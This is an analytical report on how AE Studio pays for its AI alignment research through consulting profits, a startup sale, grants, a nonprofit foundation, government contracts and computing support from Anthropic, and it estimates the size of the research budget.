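# How AE Studio Pays for Its Alignment Research

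## AE Studio's consulting business and startup studio, 2016 to 2022

AE Studio is a software and machine-learning consultancy in Los Angeles that spends part of its profits on AI alignment research. Its staff build apps, data systems and AI products for other companies, and they have also built a few startups of their own. Judd Rosenblatt founded the company in 2016 and took no money from investors, so it has had to finance itself from its own revenue. AE stands for Agency Enterprise, where "agency" means people's ability to do what they want with technology without it manipulating them.

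Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers and users intend. It has few paying customers, and philanthropic grants fund much of the work outside the large AI companies. AE Studio built its consultancy and startup studio intending to spend the profits on brain-computer interfaces, and began alignment research only in 2022.

In Ami Magazine's interview *Judd Rosenblatt // Agency Enterprise Studio*, Rosenblatt said he studied Middle Eastern languages at Yale, then turned a website for ordering one popular sandwich into Crunchbutton, a food delivery company on about 50 college campuses. He wound it down after five years. He says he could think about the long term because he realized he could live off the salary of his wife, a software developer, for the rest of his life. He refused outside funding for AE Studio, his next company, to keep control of it. This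 matters for the research because there are no outside shareholders to object when the company gives profits away.

### The original plan

AE Studio planned to build a profitable consultancy, use its profits to start companies, sell those companies, and put the proceeds into brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). A BCI combines hardware that reads brain activity with software that turns the readings into commands, so that a paralyzed person can, for example, move a cursor. *First Place in the NLB Challenge*, an AE Studio web page about its BCI work, gives the end goal as increasing human capabilities and solving AI alignment. Under this plan, people with enhanced brains would solve alignment later.

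Rosenblatt gave a second motive in *Biologically Inspired AI Alignment*, a 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Facebook and Google were working on BCI at the time, and he did not want advertising companies to own an extension of people's thoughts.

The dated statements of this plan seem to start in 2021, when a company press release called BCI a founding aspiration. In *How We Built and Sold a Startup*, the company's blogger, Brent Hodgeson (2022), listed three founding beliefs, about human agency, good business and letting talented staff incubate startups. None of them mentions BCI, though he ended the essay by promising that startup proceeds would fund a BCI operating system. Rosenblatt may well have had the whole plan in mind from the start, but the public evidence for that is his own later account.

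By that account, he first tried consulting, startups and BCI all at once and, as he told The Cognitive Revolution, "did a terrible job of all of it." He then took them one at a time, starting with consulting. Money was so tight that he rented out the office on Airbnb, and a business partner arriving for his first day found a Dutch tourist staying there.

### Client fees and client equity

Consulting is the simplest of the income sources. Clients pay for the time of developers, designers and data scientists, and AE Studio keeps what is left after salaries and overheads. Melanie Plaza, then its head of technology, called client work "the core profitable business" on *Incubating a Startup*, a podcast from the cloud-hosting company Heroku, and put the staff at about 40. By June 2021 there were 65, according to a press release from ElectricSMS (2021), AE Studio's first startup. The release also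 named Samsung and Berkshire Hathaway among the clients and reported that revenue had grown 75% in 2020.

AE Studio has not published revenue or profit for these years, so its growth rate gives little indication of how much money was available for research. Headcount is the best proxy for the size of the business, but it is a rough one because it doesn't measure margins. Plaza also said that the company gave 5% of its profits to charities, which would have left less for research.

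The second source is equity in clients. Hodgeson (2022), in *A Better Startup Equity Plan*, explained that AE Studio takes stakes in companies when it builds their first products or helps them raise their next round of investment. AE Studio gives only its work and any fee it forgoes in exchange for a stake, which may pay off years later or never. Hodgeson did not name the companies or value the stakes. AE Studio could not have used the stakes to pay a researcher's salary until someone bought them or the companies distributed profits.

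### The skunkworks

The third source is what AE Studio calls its skunkworks, a program of building startups in-house to run, spin out or sell. An employee with an idea looks for a customer willing to commit before the product exists. If the employee finds one, the company provides time and colleagues and keeps paying the employee's salary. If not, the project ends and the employee can try another. A project that grows may become a subsidiary and then a separate company.

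ElectricSMS was the first of AE Studio's startups to go through the whole process. In 2019 Wesley Magness, a product manager who had taken a startup through the accelerator Y Combinator, noticed that his roommate, who ran the vitamin subscription business Gem, was answering customer emails until three in the morning. Most of her customers had forgotten their passwords. Magness proposed letting them skip, swap or change an order by text message. He sold Gem an unlimited license in advance, which he said gave AE Studio the confidence to invest. The investment was small; according to a Heroku customer case study, the first version was built over one weekend and a single developer maintained the running product.

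ReCharge, a company that manages subscriptions for online shops, bought ElectricSMS in a deal announced on June 11, 2021. By then 220,000 people had used the product, and it had processed over $25 million of revenue for its 56 merchants. ElectricSMS's own revenue is unpublished. The sale is fairly well confirmed. ReCharge's chief executive, Oisin O'Connor, discussed it in the press release, and *ReCharge Acquires ReChargeSMS*, an entry in the deal database Mergr, gives the same date and lists AE Studio as the seller. ReCharge launched the renamed product that month and gave it to all its merchants for free (Recharge, 2021).

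The price is less well documented. The press release called the sale a "multi-million dollar cash and equity deal", and the more specific figure, $6 million in cash plus an undisclosed amount of equity, seems to come only from AE Studio, whose blogger published it the following April. There is no particular reason to doubt it. But $6 million was only about $92,000 for each of the 65 people then on staff, probably less than a year's payroll, and the company received such a payment only once in its first five years.

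Instillvideo, also called Instill, is an earlier-stage example of the same method. A prospective client wanted a custom platform for health and wellness videos. AE Studio offered to build one at its own expense, keep the product, and sign the client up as the first customer at a much lower price. The client prepaid for the first year. AE Studio's recruiting essay *What's Your Equity Worth?*, undated but written after the ElectricSMS sale, reports that Instill had $11,000 in monthly recurring revenue, or $132,000 a year, roughly the cost of one engineer.

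AE Studio launched Instillvideo publicly on March 8, 2022. Its press release, *Video Content Platform, Instill, Launches for Entrepreneurs, Instructors, and Creators* (2022), presented The Pilates Class, an online exercise business, as an early user. Six weeks later Hodgeson wrote that several successors to ElectricSMS were enjoying "explosive growth", and named Instillvideo and TokenRunners as projects following the same blueprint. There appears to be no public record of Instillvideo being sold, spun out or shut down, and Rosenblatt still mentioned only one startup sale when he told the company's story in 2024.

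### Who owns the proceeds

AE Studio is a limited liability company (LLC), whereas most startups seeking venture capital are corporations, because investors prefer them. When a corporation sells a business, it pays tax on the gain, and its owners pay tax again when the money reaches them. Hodgeson pointed out that an LLC's owners avoid the second tax. He added that an LLC can turn an internal project into a separate company without owing tax, and that it can pay its staff in profits interests, which corporations cannot issue.

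A profits interest is a right to a share of a company's profits or sale proceeds above its value on the day the right was granted. Suppose an employee receives a 0.2% profits interest in a company worth $10 million. If the company later sells for $30 million, she gets 0.2% of the $20 million increase, or $40,000. If it sells for $9 million, she gets nothing, but she hasn't paid anything for the interest. With stock options, the usual startup reward, an employee may have to pay a large sum for the shares before selling them. Options also pay out only on a sale or stock market listing, while a profits interest can also pay from ordinary profits.

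AE Studio gives its staff stakes in clients and skunkworks companies rather than equity in AE Studio itself, so each employee holds a small portfolio. Employees who leave keep 20% of their holdings, and the company takes back the rest to share with new employees. Those who leave to join a portfolio company, or the buyer of one, keep everything. That last rule would have applied to Magness, who went to ReCharge with his product, if it was already in force in 2021.

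This is generous to employees, but it leaves less money for research, a tradeoff the company's essays do not discuss. Equity that belongs to staff cannot pay for BCI or alignment work, and even the stakes that departing employees give up go to other staff. AE Studio has not published how it divides the equity between employees and the company, so the share of a startup sale that could reach research is unknown. The recruiting essay mentions "say, 20%" for the founders of a skunkworks project. As a rough guess, if that figure applied to ElectricSMS, the founders would have received $1.2 million of the cash, leaving at most $4.8 million before tax, development costs and anything due to other employees.

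### The break-even calculation

The same recruiting essay contains the company's only published arithmetic on the skunkworks. Its author compares an employee who founds a project at AE Studio with one who joins an ordinary startup as its first engineer. In both cases the expected payoff is the chance of an exit (a sale or a stock market listing), times the employee's stake, times the average size of an exit. For the ordinary startup the author assumes a 10% chance of exit and a 1% stake. The skunkworks founder has a 20% stake. The two are equally attractive when

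chance of skunkworks exit × 20% × average skunkworks exit = 10% × 1% × average startup exit

If the average exits are the same size, they cancel out, and the required chance is 10% × 1% ÷ 20% = 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The author treats this chance as the product of two probabilities, that an idea becomes "serious" and that a serious project reaches an exit. The author puts the second at about 50% and concludes that only 1 idea in 100 needs to become serious for AE Studio to be the better choice.

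The threshold depends heavily on the assumption about size. Venture investors pick startups that might become enormous, while a skunkworks project grows on consulting profits with a handful of people. Nobody has measured how their exits compare, but if the skunkworks exits are on average ten times smaller, the threshold rises tenfold, to 1 in 20.

The 50% figure is harder to defend. It rests on one sale, one product with $11,000 a month in revenue, and some unnamed "nascent ventures". In support, the author cites statistics that 42% of failed startups misjudged demand and 23% had a weak founding team. Having a customer pay in advance supposedly rules out the first problem, but one customer doesn't prove wider demand, and the startup can still fail for other reasons. If serious projects reach an exit only 10% of the time, as ordinary startups do, then 1 idea in 20 must become serious when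 exits are equal in size, and 1 in 2 when they are a tenth of the size.

The argument that employees benefit is still fairly strong. A founder who owns 20% of a company that sells for $6 million makes $1.2 million, while an engineer who owns 1% of an ordinary startup would need it to sell for $120 million to make as much. The AE Studio founder also earns a competitive salary in the meantime and can try again.

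This is a recruiting argument, though, and it does not carry over to research funding. The company pays for every project, including the failures, and keeps only the share of the proceeds that employees do not own. If it kept 80% of the cash from a sale the size of ElectricSMS's, it would receive $4.8 million. At the 1-in-200 chance of success that supposedly makes the bet worthwhile for an employee, the company's expected return is $24,000 per project, perhaps enough to pay one engineer for a couple of months. At 1 in 20, it is $240,000. A skunkworks could therefore look excellent to its employees and still lose money that might have gone to research. Giving founders a larger stake makes the work more attractive to them but also makes a loss to the company more likely.

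### What reached BCI research

The order of events suggests that consulting paid for the first BCI work. Plaza said on the Heroku podcast that the company had just hired a BCI researcher, while ElectricSMS was still being prepared for its spin-out. *The Anatomy of a Great Startup* (Hodgeson, 2021), an edited text of the conversation, was published on April 21, 2021, seven weeks before the sale. The company therefore had at least one researcher on salary before any startup money came in.

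AE Studio's total spending on BCI is not public. Its data scientists won the Neural Latents Benchmark Challenge, a competition in modeling recordings of brain activity, and the company used the prize money to sponsor a second round. It also offered cloud computing grants of $1,000 each to up to five teams, according to an early version of its web page *Brain-Computer Interfaces*. These grants, worth at most $5,000 in total, seem to be the only BCI spending for which the company ever gave a figure.

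Not all the money for AE Studio's brain-computer interface (BCI) work came from profits. Rosenblatt said in 2024 that grants had paid for some of the open-source BCI tools his staff built with outside laboratories. In May 2022 Blackrock Neurotech (2022), a maker of brain implants, announced that AE Studio would help improve the software in its system for paralyzed patients. Sumner Norman, AE Studio's chief neuroscientist, told the magazine Physics World that September that the job was to cut the time patients spend recalibrating the device (Freeman, *Brain–computer interfaces*). AE Studio's company history page now lists Blackrock among the businesses its applied side has served, so at least some of this work was probably paid. The BCI program appears to have been funded by a mixture of grants, client fees and cross-subsidy (profit from one activity paying for another that does not cover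 its costs).

Rosenblatt and his colleagues also estimated that BCI would need at least 30 years before it could substantially speed up alignment work. They came to think that advanced AI would arrive much sooner, and in 2022 they began moving the company's own research to alignment.

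## Moving the profits to alignment research, 2022 to 2024

Rosenblatt had no investors to consult, so he could change what the profits paid for while his staff kept building software for clients. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he began watching AI more closely after he had children, and that "timelines" seemed to be shrinking faster than he had hoped. In this field, the word means estimates of how long AI will take to match or surpass people at most tasks.

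Mike Vaiana, who directs the company's research and development, said in the same interview that BCI looked too slow because brain implants need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which delays each round of improvement. Researchers were still struggling to decode movements and control cursors, and making people clever enough to solve alignment was much further off.

The date of the switch is not entirely clear. AE Studio puts it in 2022 in its company history. Its alignment website attributes the change to the quick succession of OpenAI's language models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but GPT-4 came out only in March 2023. Rosenblatt also said in 2024 that he and his colleagues had got into alignment a year and a half earlier. Most likely, AE Studio became worried in 2022 and did most of the spending from 2023 onward.

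### The December 2023 agenda

AE Studio published its alignment agenda in December 2023, when it had about 150 staff. It planned to look for "neglected approaches", meaning alignment ideas it considers plausible but underexplored, and listed ten. Some were research projects, such as working out how the brain produces empathy and building something similar into AI. Three still relied on BCI, including one that would use brain signals to teach AI systems what people want.

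The company said consulting profits would pay for an alignment team, as they had paid for BCI, but it did not say how much it would spend. It also offered small prizes for outsiders' ideas. Three of the ten approaches were ways to bring other people's money or staff into the field. AE Studio would encourage entrepreneurs to start safety-focused businesses. It would lobby the US government to fund alignment research directly, and it wanted research organizations to prepare for budgets 10 to 1,000 times larger. It would also turn its own consultancy toward technical alignment work, then spread that model to many other firms.

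The agenda put AE Studio's charitable giving at 5% of revenue, whereas Plaza and Rosenblatt both said 5% of profits. For a consultancy with a 20% profit margin, 5% of revenue would be a quarter of its profits. "Revenue" was probably a slip, but AE Studio has published no accounts that would settle it.

The plan for the consultancy was more developed than the other two. In ordinary projects, a client brings an idea for a product, and AE Studio supplies and manages the engineers. Rosenblatt thought the same arrangement would suit researchers who had a promising idea but no team to test it. Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, had a theory of consciousness based on the brain's simplified model of its own attention. AE Studio's staff used the theory to build neural networks that predict their own internal states. According to the company's undated web page *AE and AI Alignment*, AE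 Studio also gave Graziano money for his research. The profits therefore paid for an outside scientist as well as the company's own engineers.

Rosenblatt believed this work had proved that senior AI engineers with no background in alignment could quickly become useful, and that they were "more productive than your average alignment researcher," but he gave no measurements. If he is right, this helps the finances a good deal, because a consultancy can move the same people between client work and research as money allows. A research group made up of specialists has no client work to give them when funding runs short.

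### The argument for many small bets

The agenda included a simple probability model to justify trying many unlikely ideas. Suppose there are *n* unexplored approaches, and each has its own small probability, *p*, of turning out to be crucial. If the approaches are independent, the chance that at least one is crucial is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If 100 independent approaches each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99%. AE Studio has continued to make this argument, and in November 2026 it still said on its website that it takes "many shots on goal".

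The arithmetic is correct, but the 63% applies to a field that tries all 100 ideas. A firm that can afford only ten has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The 1% is also an illustration rather than an estimate. If the true figure is 0.1%, the chance is less than 10% for all 100 ideas and about 1% for ten.

Funding more projects also leaves less money for each. Suppose AE Studio can pay for ten projects, each with a 1% chance of success, and considers running twenty on half the budget each. Whether that is wise depends on how much the smaller budget would lower each project's chance.

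| Projects | Effect of the budget | Chance for each | Chance that at least one is crucial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Full funding | 1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | Half the money, slightly worse odds | 0.7% | 13.1% |
| 20 | Half the money, half the odds | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 20 | Too little money to do the work properly | 0.2% | 3.9% |

Spreading the money across ideas helps only if the first dollars spent on an idea achieve more than the later ones. That is plausible for early tests, since two engineers can sometimes find out in a few weeks that an idea is hopeless, but less plausible once an idea looks good and needs testing on large, expensive models.

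The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because many of the company's ideas come from neuroscience and could fail for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that brain-inspired methods are useless for alignment, and that each project otherwise has a 2% chance of being crucial. Each project's overall chance is still 1%, but 100 such projects have a 43% chance of including a crucial one, compared with 63% if they were independent. For ten projects, the chance falls only from 9.6% to 9.1%. A company the size of AE Studio should therefore worry more about how few projects it can fund than about how similar they are.

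So the model is a better argument for persuading others to fund neglected ideas than for anything AE Studio could do with its own profits. The company did try to persuade others. It surveyed more than 100 alignment researchers, who on the whole did not think current research covered the plausible approaches. This supports the premise that many ideas remain untried, though it can't show that any of them has a 1% chance of working.

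Rosenblatt told The Cognitive Revolution that, somewhat to his surprise, the alignment projects had all succeeded so far, although under the model nearly every one should fail. He was presumably counting a positive research result as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a method that proves crucial to alignment.

### The case for alignment startups

In May 2024 AE Studio turned to investors as a potentially larger source of money. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* (2024), an essay whose co-authors included the forum writer Vaniver, argued that investors might put more into for-profit companies than donors would give to nonprofits. It also argued that successful companies would produce wealthy, technically skilled people who could fund the next ones, and that paying customers would show founders whether they were making progress, which is hard to judge when the goal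 is as large as solving alignment.

The co-authors expected many billions of dollars to go to alignment over the next decade. Open Philanthropy, then a leading funder of AI safety, hoped to double its spending on global catastrophic risks within a few years. The co-authors thought the field had too few organizations that could use that much money well, and that people should practice by directing thousands or millions of dollars before they had to direct billions.

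Several readers had doubts. One had watched startups fail because the founders' goals clashed with their duties to investors, and recommended that any purpose-driven company become a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company have a legal duty to consider its stated purpose as well as shareholders' returns. AE Studio agreed but called these companies "B corps", and a commenter pointed out that B Corp is only a voluntary private certification. Rosenblatt also accepted that safety startups might start optimizing for whatever appeals to investors, but he hoped that investors who care about AI safety would think further ahead than most. The few such investors who existed then may well have done so, but a startup that needs tens of millions of dollars will probably have to raise money from others too. AE Studio's own experience doesn't show whether a startup can do this without compromising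 its goals, because AE Studio never had to please investors.

A venture fund can survive the failure of most of its companies because it owns stakes in many, while a founder has only one company. A commenter worried that founders naively adopt their funders' appetite for risk. Rosenblatt suggested something like a "windfall trust", through which safety startups would own small stakes in one another. If fifty startups each put 1% of their equity into a pool and one of them became worth $10 billion, the pool's stake in that company would be worth $100 million, or $2 million for each company's founders. That would protect the founders' finances fairly well, but it would not give them back the years they had spent on a failed approach.

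The objection about publishing went unanswered. A commenter who worked at an AI startup noted that founders and investors make large sums from a stock market listing or a sale to a bigger company. If superhuman AI is three to five years away, a sale to a large AI company desperate for alignment expertise looks more realistic, and a startup hoping for one has a reason to keep its discoveries secret. The commenter thought this manageable, since plenty of companies make money from software they give away. The reply covered only listings and the possibility that they might become quicker. AE Studio pays for its research with consulting profits, so it does not need to save its findings for a buyer.

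The co-authors raised the concern that commercial alignment work would speed up progress in AI capabilities. A startup might discover better training methods, increase demand for AI, or gradually become an ordinary AI company that uses safety as marketing. They answered that researchers working on AI capabilities outnumber alignment researchers by orders of magnitude, so a few more startups would make a negligible difference and might even draw money and talent away from companies that ignore alignment. One co-author guessed in the comments that voluntary restraint slows capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving progress on safety.

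No data supports that guess. The co-authors also cited their survey, in which about 70% of alignment researchers disagreed that research should be avoided if it might advance capabilities, but they were judging their own line of work. Almost any company could also say that its contribution is negligible. The argument is strongest for small firms doing work that big AI companies neglect, and gets weaker as a startup grows and its customers ask for more capable products.

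Customers can also pull a company toward methods that work on today's AI but will fail on more powerful systems. The co-authors took this risk seriously, but they hoped that researchers would notice when a method began to fail, could use the failure as evidence of danger, and might find a better version by continuing to work on it. They admitted that a very sudden jump in AI abilities would make such failures harder to catch in time.

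### What came of the startup plan

AE Studio intended to produce some of these companies itself. It would hire technically strong people for consulting work that was "mostly-not-alignment-yet", let them learn how to satisfy clients and run projects, and then help them found alignment startups in the skunkworks, the program that had produced ElectricSMS. It expected alignment to eventually make up most of its consulting business as demand grew. Rosenblatt wrote in the comments that the company had not yet started incubating alignment startups but hoped to by late 2024 or early 2025. He added that few organizations resembled AE Studio and that founding a startup was easier than founding another company like it, which makes the plan to have other consultancies copy the model look less likely to succeed.

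There appears to be no public record of an alignment company spun out of AE Studio. In its summary of what followed the essay, AE Studio mentions only some investments in alignment-focused companies, without naming them or giving their value. The investments went into the equity plan for staff, so any gains would go at least partly to employees rather than to research. AE Studio was still offering the spin-out route to job applicants in 2026, but the alignment organization it later founded, the AI Alignment Foundation, is a nonprofit.

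These investments also cast some doubt on the company's claim that it has no financial incentive to hasten artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. AE Studio said it gave staff the stakes so they could share in a much larger "post-human economy", and the stakes would probably be worth more if that economy came sooner. That creates some incentive to hasten AGI, though surely a weaker one than at a company building it.

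The essay also announced an "upcoming" competition with $50,000 in seed funding, less than half of what one engineer costs for a year. Existing safety businesses and people with promising ideas could enter, and AI safety experts and business leaders would judge the entries. A reader who asked about the terms was told that details would follow in a later post. There seems to be no public record of that post or of a winner.

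### Goodfire and the Foresight grant

AE Studio got further with its idea of selling alignment work to clients. In 2024 it began working for Goodfire, a startup in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. AE Studio called the collaboration "a major milestone" in uniting the two halves of the company, and Goodfire appears to have been its first major alignment client. Goodfire reported in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it had raised $50 million from Menlo Ventures, the AI company Anthropic and others less than a year after its founding.

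Goodfire sells access to Ember, a hosted service that lets customers examine and adjust the internal features of a language model. Vaiana said that one AE Studio developer was doing ordinary software work for Goodfire, such as building the user interface, while a data scientist was helping Goodfire's systems serve hundreds or thousands of users at once. Standard tools could not do this because they return only a model's output, and Goodfire also had to return information about the model's internal state.

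The price of the contract is not public, but the two people working on it made up just over 1% of AE Studio's staff of about 160. They were building Goodfire's product, not pursuing AE Studio's own research ideas. An AE Studio hiring post still lists Goodfire among what the company is "doing in alignment", next to its research projects. Estimates of AE Studio's alignment spending may therefore include work that clients paid for. By June 2026 AE Studio was advertising safety testing and commissioned alignment research alongside its usual AI products.

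Grants were another source of funding. Carauleanu, a researcher at AE Studio, leads its work on self-other overlap, which trains an AI model to represent itself and others in similar ways, in the hope of making it less deceptive. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) presented the method in December 2024. In a post summarizing the paper, AE Studio credited the AI Safety Grants program of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds and hosts research on emerging technologies, and noted "additional support from AE Studio".

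This seems to conflict with what Rosenblatt told The Cognitive Revolution a few months earlier, before the US election. He said that only company profits went into the alignment work and that "we haven't taken external funding", though he was open to grants in future. Vaiana described the research's unpublished language model experiments in the same interview, so the work was already under way, though the grant might have arrived later. Rosenblatt may have meant only money from investors, or may have considered the grant too small to mention.

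The size of Foresight Institute's grant to AE Studio is unknown. According to Foresight's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), individual grants typically run from $10,000 to over $300,000, so this one could have paid for anything from one engineer for a month to two engineers for a year. AE Studio has also sponsored Foresight events, so the net contribution from Foresight was smaller than the grant, perhaps much smaller.

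Before that, two nonprofit funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center for AI Safety, had paid for work by Carauleanu, the lead researcher, on what cognitive science could offer alignment. Grants thus helped start the line of research that AE Studio's profits later supported, and another grant then helped continue it. The company was still describing its alignment research as "self-funded and independent" in 2025.

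## The nonprofit, outside grants and the alignment budget, 2025 to 2026

By 2026 AE Studio had stopped describing its research as simply "self-funded". In May 2026, a summary of its website written for AI agents said the funding came from "a mix of grants, self-funded work, and commissionable engagements". In the commissionable engagements, clients can order new research or pay for a project already on the agenda. AE Studio's alignment page, *We do alignment work on neglected approaches*, calls the team "Independent and grant-funded". The page is undated but links to articles from the summer of 2026.

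The company's recruiting and marketing changed less. In a 2026 job advertisement, AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, applicants could still read that the company uses its profits to fund safety research. In a July newsletter, AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic*, the company wrote that consulting "funds the research with no strings attached". (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.)

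Most of these statements can be true together. If profits pay for half the research and grants pay for the other half, the team is grant-funded and profits also fund research. "No strings attached" can describe only the profits, because grant-makers and clients expect particular work. The unqualified "self-funded" is the hardest to defend, since a Foresight grant had already supported self-other overlap in 2024. Grants also seem to be routine now. In another advertisement, *Alignment Research Manager*, AE Studio told applicants that projects usually involve several stakeholders, grants or research partners, and that "some are internal research".

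AE Studio has not published what share of its alignment budget comes from profits and what share comes from grants. Those shares matter more than the wording "profits fund research." If a grant pays for $1 million of work that the company was going to fund anyway, it frees $1 million of profit. The owners could spend that money on more research or keep it, and the phrase would be true either way.

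### The AI Alignment Foundation

The AI Alignment Foundation (AIAF) is a US charity that AE Studio founded to advance neglected alignment research. Its funders include Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy that also supports neuroscience. AIAF lists four active research projects, including self-other overlap and gradient routing, a way of confining what a model learns to chosen parts of the model. AE Studio lists the same four projects as its own, under the same or similar names.

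AIAF's founding date is not public. AE Studio left the foundation out of the company history it published in 2025, and in May 2026 it still described its research arm as an "in-house research lab". By that summer, AIAF was recruiting research fellows. The foundation probably became active around the first half of 2026, though AE Studio may have registered it earlier.

There seems to be no public list of directors either. The foundation has a head of research partnerships, and the AI Alignment Foundation has advertised for a chief of staff to handle grant applications, government proposals and donors. The researchers appear to work for AE Studio, which advertises their jobs and counts them as its own team.

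According to AE Studio (2026), AIAF runs the fellowship and AE Studio's alignment team provides the research direction. Six fellows each receive $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time research, or $72,000 in total, plus computing and a trip to Los Angeles. The stipend is equivalent to $78,000 a year, less than half the lowest salary AE Studio advertises for a researcher, so the fellowship is a fairly cheap way to try out people and ideas.

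It is less clear how the larger sums move. In a recruiting text, AE Studio wrote that it puts its money "into alignment research through the AI Alignment Foundation". But if AE Studio employs the researchers, the foundation must either pay the company for their work or spend its money on other things while the company covers the salaries. There appears to be no publicly available service contract, grant agreement or tax return that would show which it does.

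This makes the company's contribution easy to overestimate. Suppose AE Studio gives AIAF $2 million, outside funders give $1 million, and AIAF pays all $3 million to AE Studio for research. Adding the company's gift to its research spending would give $5 million, although only $3 million of research took place. If the work costs AE Studio the full $3 million, its net contribution is $2 million. If the work costs $2.4 million, AE Studio makes a $600,000 profit and its net contribution falls to $1.4 million.

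A charity makes outside money easier to raise. American donors can deduct their gifts, and a private foundation has less paperwork when it gives to a public charity than when it funds a company. AE Studio could have raised some grants without a charity, as it did from Foresight. Companies could also apply to the British government's main alignment fund, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

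The size of the grants AIAF received is unknown. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that made awards of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025, but AIAF's British money may have come from a different program. Anthropic is one of the fund's backers, so a grant from the fund could include some of Anthropic's money.

### When a charity pays its founder's company

US law lets a 501(c)(3) charity pay the company that founded it a fair price for work that advances the charity's mission. The charity has to serve the public and may not pass its earnings to insiders as profit.

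Section 4958 of the tax code penalizes overpayment by public charities. Suppose a charity pays its founder's company $1 million for research worth $800,000. The company must return the extra $200,000 with interest and pay a 25% tax on that amount, or $50,000. If it doesn't return the money in time, it owes a further tax of 200%, or $400,000. A board can guard against this by having directors with no stake in the deal approve it in advance, comparing the price with what others charge, and writing down its reasons. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) then presumes the price is fair unless it has evidence to the contrary. AIAF may well do all this, but outsiders can't check while its directors and contracts are private.

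The rules are much stricter for a private foundation, which is what a charity usually becomes if nearly all its money comes from one company or family. With narrow exceptions, a private foundation cannot buy services from a major donor's company, even below the market price. To avoid this status, a charity funded by gifts and grants normally needs about a third of its support to come from the general public, governments or other public charities, though a tenth is sometimes enough. New charities have five years to meet this test. The British grant may therefore help AIAF's legal position as well as its research.

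The charity's annual returns should eventually provide some answers. Public charities must report business deals with insiders, or with companies that insiders control, on Schedule L of their returns, as ProPublica's *Pacific Neuroscience Institute Foundation* explains for an unrelated charity. A return for the calendar year 2026 is due in May 2027, and the charity can get a six-month extension.

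### Government contracts

DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, also funds AE Studio's Sleeper Agents project, on detecting and removing hidden deceptive behavior in language models. AE Studio takes part in DARPA's AICRAFT program as well, which consists of short alignment projects with partner laboratories. AE Studio has not given a dollar figure for either.

Officials have also assessed the company's work as "Awardable" on three government marketplaces, one each run by the Pentagon's AI office, DARPA, and IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research body). The label makes it easier for an agency to buy the work, but it isn't evidence that any agency has paid for it.

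An agency that signs a contract pays for agreed work. The payment can cover researchers' salaries, and any fee above cost adds to AE Studio's profits. But the company can't move the researchers to a more unusual idea halfway through, as it could if it were paying them itself. These contracts bring alignment closer to being another line of consulting, which is what the company hoped for in 2023.

### What Anthropic pays for

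AE Studio's best-publicized recent research is a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), developed in collaboration with Anthropic, which provided computing power. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues added small removable modules to language models and trained them so that dangerous knowledge, of virology for example, collected in one module. A developer can delete that module and leave the rest of the model almost unchanged.

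The computing was probably worth much less than the researchers' time. The largest models had 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By the usual rules of thumb, training one takes about 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or roughly 2,000 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At $3 an hour, that is $6,000. The team needed several runs at that size, many smaller ones, and presumably some that failed, so the total may have been tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps more. It is unknown whether Anthropic also gives AIAF cash.

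AE Studio promises recruits "none of the incentives of the race to superintelligence". Anthropic, one of the leading companies in that race, gives AE Studio publicity as well as computing. In the *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter sent three weeks after the first, AE Studio reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pointed to the research as a promising way to make open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) safer. If the two companies fell out, AE Studio would lose a funder, a research partner and a good deal of publicity.

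There is no sign that Anthropic influenced the results. Roland and colleagues called the research preliminary, and Anthropic wrote that it had not used GRAM in its production models and might never do so. Anthropic is more likely to affect which ideas get tested, because a project that appeals to its staff comes with computing and collaborators. AE Studio might also hesitate to publish something that would embarrass Anthropic. Consulting profits offer some protection, because they help AE Studio pay its researchers without Anthropic's support.

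Rosenblatt has a more direct conflict of interest. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, he proposed a national strategy for American open-weight models centered on GRAM, which AE Studio offers on the Pentagon's marketplace. His company could therefore gain from the policy he recommends. The paper and code are free, so any gain would come from services such as adapting the method for an agency. He may be right about the policy, but his readers should know about his interest in it.

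### Estimating the budget

AE Studio has never published an alignment budget, but its job advertisements allow a rough estimate. It has a "core alignment team" of 25 researchers and offers US-based candidates $180,000 to $240,000 a year. If everyone on the team earned a salary in that range, pay would total $4.5 million to $6 million a year.

The team may be smaller than 25 in practice. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, gives an outside estimate of 15 full-time equivalents. The team may have grown since then, or some of the 25 may spend part of their time on client work. The last column below adds a guessed 25% to the cost for benefits and payroll taxes.

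| Full-time researchers | Salary | Annual pay | With 25% for benefits and taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $180,000 | $2.7 million | $3.4 million |
| 15 | $240,000 | $3.6 million | $4.5 million |
| 25 | $180,000 | $4.5 million | $5.6 million |
| 25 | $240,000 | $6.0 million | $7.5 million |

These calculations are illustrative. Researchers outside the United States may earn less, and the table leaves out computing, research managers and gifts to outside scientists. It also estimates the cost of the research regardless of who pays for it. Still, a budget of a few million dollars a year seems about right, and $20 million would be surprising.

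AE Studio reported receiving $6 million in cash from selling ElectricSMS. That would pay 25 researchers for 12 to 16 months, before deducting tax and the founders' share. To support the team from startup sales alone, the company would need a sale of that size nearly every year, and it has announced only one in a decade.

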